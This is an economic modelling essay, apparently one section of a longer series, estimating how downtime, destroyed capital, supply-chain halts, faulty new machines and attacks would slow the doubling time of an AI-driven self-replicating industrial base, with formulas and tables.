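Stoppages, destructive shocks and shared swings in output each subtract something from the growth rate, so a single formula can combine them:

growth rate = A × a − d − λε − v

As before, A is availability, λ is the number of destructive shocks per year, and δ is the share of capital each shock destroys. The logarithmic loss, ε, is −ln(1 − δ). The last term, v, is the volatility drag from any other swings in yearly growth that all sites share, and equals half the variance of those swings.

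The term λε is exact when each shock strikes the whole base at once. If shocks strike many sites separately and the sites share their new machines, the yearly loss is closer to λδ. The difference, λ × (ε − δ), is the extra yearly loss when shocks strike all sites together. The drag v is usually small, so the examples below set it to zero. Shared swings with a standard deviation of 0.1 per year would give v = 0.005 and add less than three days to the doubling time in the reference case.

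### What the published estimates include

No published estimate of an industrial explosion appears to subtract disruptions explicitly, so the combined results below are new calculations.

The two methods in Davidson and Hadshar's appendix allow for construction time, labour costs and better management, but have no term for stoppages or destroyed capital. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* mentions catastrophic disruption only as a reason people might value the future less and therefore save less. In a later essay, Binder considers whether slow adoption, regulation or tasks that are hard to automate could stop an industrial explosion, but does not consider breakdowns, disasters or attacks.

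Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* comes closest to recalculating doubling times with disruptions. It adds a fixed delay for loading, storage and transport to every link in the supply chain, then recalculates the maximum growth rate. But these are routine delays that affect every delivery, not random events.

One recent model leaves disruptions out on purpose. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, model the number of humanoid robots under various scenarios, and list among their assumptions that production shocks and wars are not represented explicitly. Their model does include a retirement rate for robots. Robots that build robots become self-amplifying when each one produces new robots faster than old ones retire, which means that production divided by retirement has to exceed 1. (In the full model, productivity per robot also changes as the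 number of robots rises.)

The same ratio for the reference case is 0.80/0.10, or 8. Disruptions lower the numerator by reducing running time and raise the denominator by destroying capital, so the ratio becomes A × a / (d + λε). It is still 2.8 in the worst case in the next table, so disruptions of that size would slow the industry a great deal without stopping its growth.

### From the reference case to a bad case

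The table starts from the reference case, which has no downtime. The 7% and 12% rows use the two readings of the McKinsey Global Institute's expert survey, and the 1% row uses the rough figure for a large industrial economy in an ordinary year.

| Time lost | Capital destroyed | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) | Added days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.700 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1% | None | 0.692 | 1.00 | 4 |
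| 2% (one month after every 48) | None | 0.684 | 1.01 | 9 |
| 2% (one month after every 48) | 10% every 5 years | 0.663 | 1.05 | 20 |
| 7% | None | 0.644 | 1.08 | 31 |
| 12% | None | 0.604 | 1.15 | 57 |
| 12% | 10% every 5 years | 0.583 | 1.19 | 73 |
| 25% | 20% every 2 years | 0.388 | 1.78 | 290 |

The last row describes something like a long war or a badly designed industry. Losing a quarter of the time would add 145 days to the doubling time on its own, and losing a fifth of the capital every two years would add 69. Together they add 290 days, more than the sum of 214, because a given cut in growth lengthens the doubling time more when growth is already slow.

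One can also work backwards and ask how much disruption it would take to lengthen the doubling time by a given amount. If k is the new doubling time divided by the old one, then

share of time lost = (1 − d/a) × (1 − 1/k)

| Increase in doubling time | Time lost | Or a shock that halves the base once every |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 11 years |
| 50% | 29% | 3 years |
| 100% | 44% | 2 years |

An industry that loses about 1% of its time is far below all of these thresholds. The 12% figure exceeds the first but is well short of the second. Stoppages would have to take almost four times as much running time as in the high reading of the survey to lengthen the doubling time from one year to two.

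### Slower and faster industries

A doubling time of three years is a reasonable slow case. It is about the average doubling time of yearly output across the five kinds of robot that Denain and Rivière studied, though output can grow faster or slower than the industrial base.

A doubling time of one month is near the fast end of what seems possible for recognisable kinds of machine. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a solar power system designed for rapid copying, with thin panels and other parts built to last one year instead of 25. The system and the factories that make it could double in about ten days to a month, even with a twelve-day delay at every link in the supply chain. Binder thinks robots and computer chips might take longer to copy because they need longer supply chains. A reader commenting on Part 3 gets about five weeks with a different approach, which is to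 make most machines five times smaller so that they work faster.

The table keeps depreciation at 0.10 per year and changes the gross rate to give each starting speed. The entries show how much longer the doubling time becomes.

| Disruption | Three-year doubling | One-year doubling | One-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of time lost | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| 12% of time lost | 21% | 16% | 14% |
| 10% of capital destroyed every 5 years | 10% | 3% | 0.3% |
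| 20% of capital destroyed every 2 years | 93% | 19% | 1.4% |
| 25% of time lost and 20% of capital destroyed every 2 years | 529% | 80% | 36% |
| New capital starts work a week late | 0.6% | 1.5% | 15% |

Destruction is the main danger to the slow industry. Losing a fifth of its capital every two years nearly doubles its three-year doubling time, and adding the stoppages raises it to almost 19 years. The one-month industry regrows a loss of that proportion in about ten days, and destruction and stoppages together lengthen its doubling time only from 30 days to 41.

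Late shipments are the main danger to the fast industry. They slow its growth far more than fires do, because a week's delay is almost a quarter of its doubling time. An industry growing this fast would need to focus on keeping deliveries prompt, while a slow one would benefit more from strengthening its buildings.

Lost running time lengthens the doubling time at every speed. To double it, stoppages would have to take up 35% of the time in the three-year industry, 44% in the reference case and 49% in the one-month industry. The small differences come from depreciation.

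For the fastest industry, the formula probably overstates the effect of long halts at individual sites, since few of its sites are old enough to have halted. If new sites start out running and each halts independently for a month after an average of four years' running, the doubling time rises by 1.2%, not the 2% the formula gives. But a month-long halt at every site at once would delay this industry's growth by a full doubling time.

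### Subtracting only what is missing

The reference case includes no downtime, so one can subtract the full loss from it. Most published estimates already include some downtime, and the right correction depends on where their figures come from.

Binder's utilisation levels draw on a survey of American plants. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Instructions for the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization* (2010) told the plants' managers to allow for normal downtime, maintenance and repair when estimating full production. For a national emergency, managers were to assume minimal downtime and running as close to 168 hours a week as possible. Both estimates assume that labour, materials and utilities are fully available, so a plant that stops because a supplier has burned down or the power has failed doesn't lower either figure. The Bureau's current definition of full capacity still refers to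 normal and realistic operating conditions.

| Starting estimate | Lost time already in it | What to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Observed output per unit of capital | All stoppages in the year measured, plus idle time from weak demand | Only events rarer or worse than that year's |
| Full production | Normal downtime and repairs | Halts from missing supplies or power, and disasters |
| Emergency | Minimal downtime | The same, and perhaps some ordinary downtime |
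| 168 hours a week | None | All downtime, halts and disasters |

Davidson and Hadshar's first method belongs in the top row because it uses American manufacturers' actual output in 2022, which already reflects stoppages. Subtracting 12% of running time would lengthen its 1.8-year doubling time by about four months, almost all of which would come from counting stoppages twice.

Their second method calculates how soon a robot pays for itself, assuming that it works day and night. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar calculation, in which robots earn enough in six months to double their number. Here lost time does need to be subtracted. If the robots lost 12% of their working hours, doubling would take almost seven months.

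The emergency level is harder to correct because it is unclear how much downtime it already includes. With robots and computing at cost, it gives growth of 0.79 per year and a doubling time of 0.88 years. Subtracting 1% for halts caused by missing supplies or power lengthens the doubling time by only four days. But Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes this level as including realistic downtime, while the survey's wording is "minimal downtime". Managers may have been too optimistic, particularly since the survey's instructions also include machinery that would need extensive reconditioning before it could run. If they had left out ordinary downtime, and it took 10% of the time, the full correction would be about 45 days. The right correction is therefore between 4 and 45 days.

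At 168 hours a week, all downtime is lost production time. Ordinary downtime of 10% and supply halts of 1% lower the growth rate from 1.26 to 1.11 per year and lengthen the doubling time by 27 days, from 0.55 to 0.62 years. This may slightly overstate the effect, because Binder based the ceiling on real plants' output and working hours, which may already include short halts during shifts.

Destroyed capital can also be counted twice. The official depreciation rates that Binder uses are based on the ages at which firms retired their equipment, so they should already account for machines that broke beyond repair or burned in ordinary fires. λε should cover only losses from disasters beyond these.

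The same rates also include obsolescence, which Part 1 calls a large share of measured depreciation. Machines don't become obsolete in a calculation that holds technology fixed, so the reference value of 0.10 may be too high. If half of it were obsolescence, the doubling time would fall by 24 days, to 0.92 years. That is nearly three times as much as halting the industry for a month every four years adds to the doubling time.

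### Disruptions compared with other uncertainties

Several other assumptions affect the doubling time more than disruptions do. The table takes pairs of growth rates from Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* and adds two levels of disruption, calculated from the emergency rate of 0.79.

| Change in assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) | Added days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of time lost | 0.79 to 0.78 | 0.88 to 0.89 | 4 |
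| 12% of time lost | 0.79 to 0.68 | 0.88 to 1.01 | 50 |
| Buildings take two years to construct instead of six months | 0.70 to 0.59 | 0.99 to 1.17 | 67 |
| Plants run at the emergency level instead of 168 hours a week | 1.26 to 0.79 | 0.55 to 0.88 | 120 |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.79 to 0.46 | 0.88 to 1.51 | 230 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.59 to 0.32 | 1.17 to 2.17 | 362 |

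(The construction row follows Binder in assuming that materials wait on average for half of the construction period.)

Measured disruptions of about 1% have a negligible effect compared with the other factors. Disruptions of 12% affect the doubling time about as much as slow construction does, so a forecaster who models build lags carefully has no good reason to leave them out. Whether the owners of an automated industry reinvest nearly everything or consume a good part of it matters about seven times as much as whether plants lose 12% of their time.

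How fully plants are used also matters more than how often they fail. According to the Federal Reserve's *Capacity Utilization* series, American manufacturers produce about three-quarters of what they could sustain on a realistic work schedule. Using the remaining quarter would raise output by about a third, while losing 12% of running time would lower it by 12%.

Uncertainty about production methods mostly works in the other direction. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a doubling time of four to eight months. An industry that would take eight months without disruptions, but lost 12% of its time to them, would still double in about nine months.

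### Smaller by a lot, later by a little

How much disruptions matter depends on whether one is interested in the industry's size at a given date or in when it reaches a given size. In the reference case, an undisturbed industry grows about 1,100-fold in ten years. If it loses 12% of its time, it grows 420-fold and ends up 2.6 times smaller, but it reaches the undisturbed size only 1.6 years late.

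Both figures describe the same gap. An industry growing at these rates multiplies by 2.6 in 1.6 years, so even a modest delay means a large difference in size. The delay grows in proportion to the time the undisturbed industry would have needed. It is 16% of that time, or about two months by the first doubling and over three years by the twentieth.

| Disruption | Size after ten years, compared with no disruption | Delay in reaching the undisturbed ten-year size |
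|---|---|---|
| 1% of time lost | 8% smaller | 6 weeks |
| 2% of time lost | 15% smaller | 12 weeks |
| 12% of time lost | 2.6 times smaller | 1.6 years |
| 25% of time lost and 20% of capital destroyed every 2 years | More than 22 times smaller | 8 years |

A delay of 1.6 years is minor for someone asking when the world will have a vastly larger industrial base. Binder points out that nobody knows whether AI able to do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter next to that uncertainty. The same applies to a few years of delay from disruptions.

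For two rivals, relative size matters more. If they start equal and only one of them loses 12% of its time to disruptions, the other is 21% larger after two years and 2.6 times as large after ten. Disruptions that strike both equally don't change their relative size. Saving affects relative size more than reliability does. In an example from Part 1, after two years a country that reinvests everything produces twice as much as one that reinvests half.

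### Chains without buffers

The calculations so far assume a given share of lost time, but that share could be much higher than in today's economy. Even though each stage works 99% of the time, the 50-stage chain with no stocks between stages runs only 61% of the time and doubles in 1.8 years. Even without disasters, this is as bad as the last row of the scenario table.

Whether a real industry could avoid this depends on how long the halts last. If they average one day, stocking three days' supply of each stage's product would prevent 95% of the lost time. If the stocks together equal three days of the industry's whole output, they would tie up about 0.7% of its capital, and the doubling time would fall from 1.8 to 1.03 years.

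If halts instead last a month on average, with the same 99% availability, a three-day stock has almost no effect. The best stock is about two months of output, which ties up 13% of the capital and still leaves a doubling time of 1.27 years. Both examples assume that recovery times are exponentially distributed and that suppliers can refill the stocks between halts.

Having many plants at each stage is a cheaper protection against long halts than holding stocks. With ten plants per stage, the doubling time falls to 1.15 years. The objection is therefore strongest in the first few doublings, while some stages still have only one plant, and for halts that last weeks.

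### Unreliable new machines

A self-expanding industry would also be sensitive to early failures because so much of its capital would be under a year old. Suppose machines are idle 25% of the time in their first year and 5% afterwards. The industry then loses 15% of its operating time and doubles in 1.19 years. If new machines are idle half of the time, the industry loses 25% and doubles in 1.39 years. Even these failure rates, several times higher than those in today's plants, don't double the doubling time. But in an industry that would otherwise double every month, nearly all of the machines would be new, so having them idle for half of their first year would raise the doubling time to two months.

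Robots are the least tested part of such an industry, but robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. If half of all robots were out of order at any time, the industry would need twice as many. Judging by Part 1's growth rates for different robot and computing costs, this would lower the emergency rate from 0.79 to roughly 0.74 and add about three weeks to the doubling time. This estimate assumes that broken robots are easy to replace. Growth would slow more if they damaged machine tools or blocked production lines.

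Faults could also accumulate as machines copy machines, which would be more worrying. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) presents a toy model of spacecraft that build copies of themselves. Each generation works slightly less well than the last and takes longer to copy itself, so expansion slows over 40 generations. According to the paper, too little is known about self-replicating machines to make the model realistic.

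In the growth equation, such faults would lower the gross rate a little more with each generation. If every generation of machines were 1% less productive than the last, the doubling time would rise from 0.99 years to 1.11 years after 10 generations and 1.59 years after 40. A constant disruption rate can't describe this because the losses keep growing.

Unlike the spacecraft in the model, factories can have human or robotic inspectors who measure each new machine against a fixed standard and scrap the bad ones, so wear in one lathe need not cause defects in the lathes it helps make. Scrapping 1% of new machines in every generation would reduce the industry's output by 1%, the same as losing 1% of its running time, and the loss would not grow from one generation to the next.

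### Deliberate attack

Attackers choose their targets and can return whenever repairs are nearly complete, so attacks can do far more harm than random shocks that destroy the same amount of capital. American and British bombers kept the German synthetic fuel plant at Leuna at 9% of capacity, below the 12.5% availability at which growth stops in the reference case. An industry held at 9% would shrink by about 2.8% a year through wear alone. Attackers could do this to a whole industry by repeatedly hitting one stage that every other stage needs.

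Destroying a large industry piece by piece is much harder. Just to stop its growth, attackers would have to destroy half of its capital about once per doubling time.

Attackers with a fixed stock of weapons can destroy a fixed amount of capital each year rather than a fixed share. If they destroy capital equal to half the industry's starting size every year, spread evenly, the first doubling takes 2.1 years, the second 1.3 and the third 1.1, because the same damage is a smaller share of a larger industry. If they destroy more than 70% of the starting size each year, the industry shrinks from the beginning and never recovers. The outcome therefore depends mostly on how large the industry is when the attacks start and on whether the attackers' own production is also growing. A rival with its own self-expanding industry could keep destroying the same share every year.

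Wartime production shows that output can grow quickly under attack. In figures collected by Denain and Rivière, Soviet tank production rose by a factor of 1.91 a year during the Second World War, up from 1.32 before the war, even though German forces occupied much of the country's industrial west. At that rate, output doubled in about 13 months. American tank factories, which were not bombed, increased their output 4.47-fold a year. Much of the Soviet increase came from switching existing factories to tanks, so it is weak evidence about how fast an entire industrial base could grow.

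Records of past disasters can't be used to estimate λ for attacks like these, because a rival would have the strongest reason to attack when an industrial explosion was just beginning and the base was still small enough to destroy.
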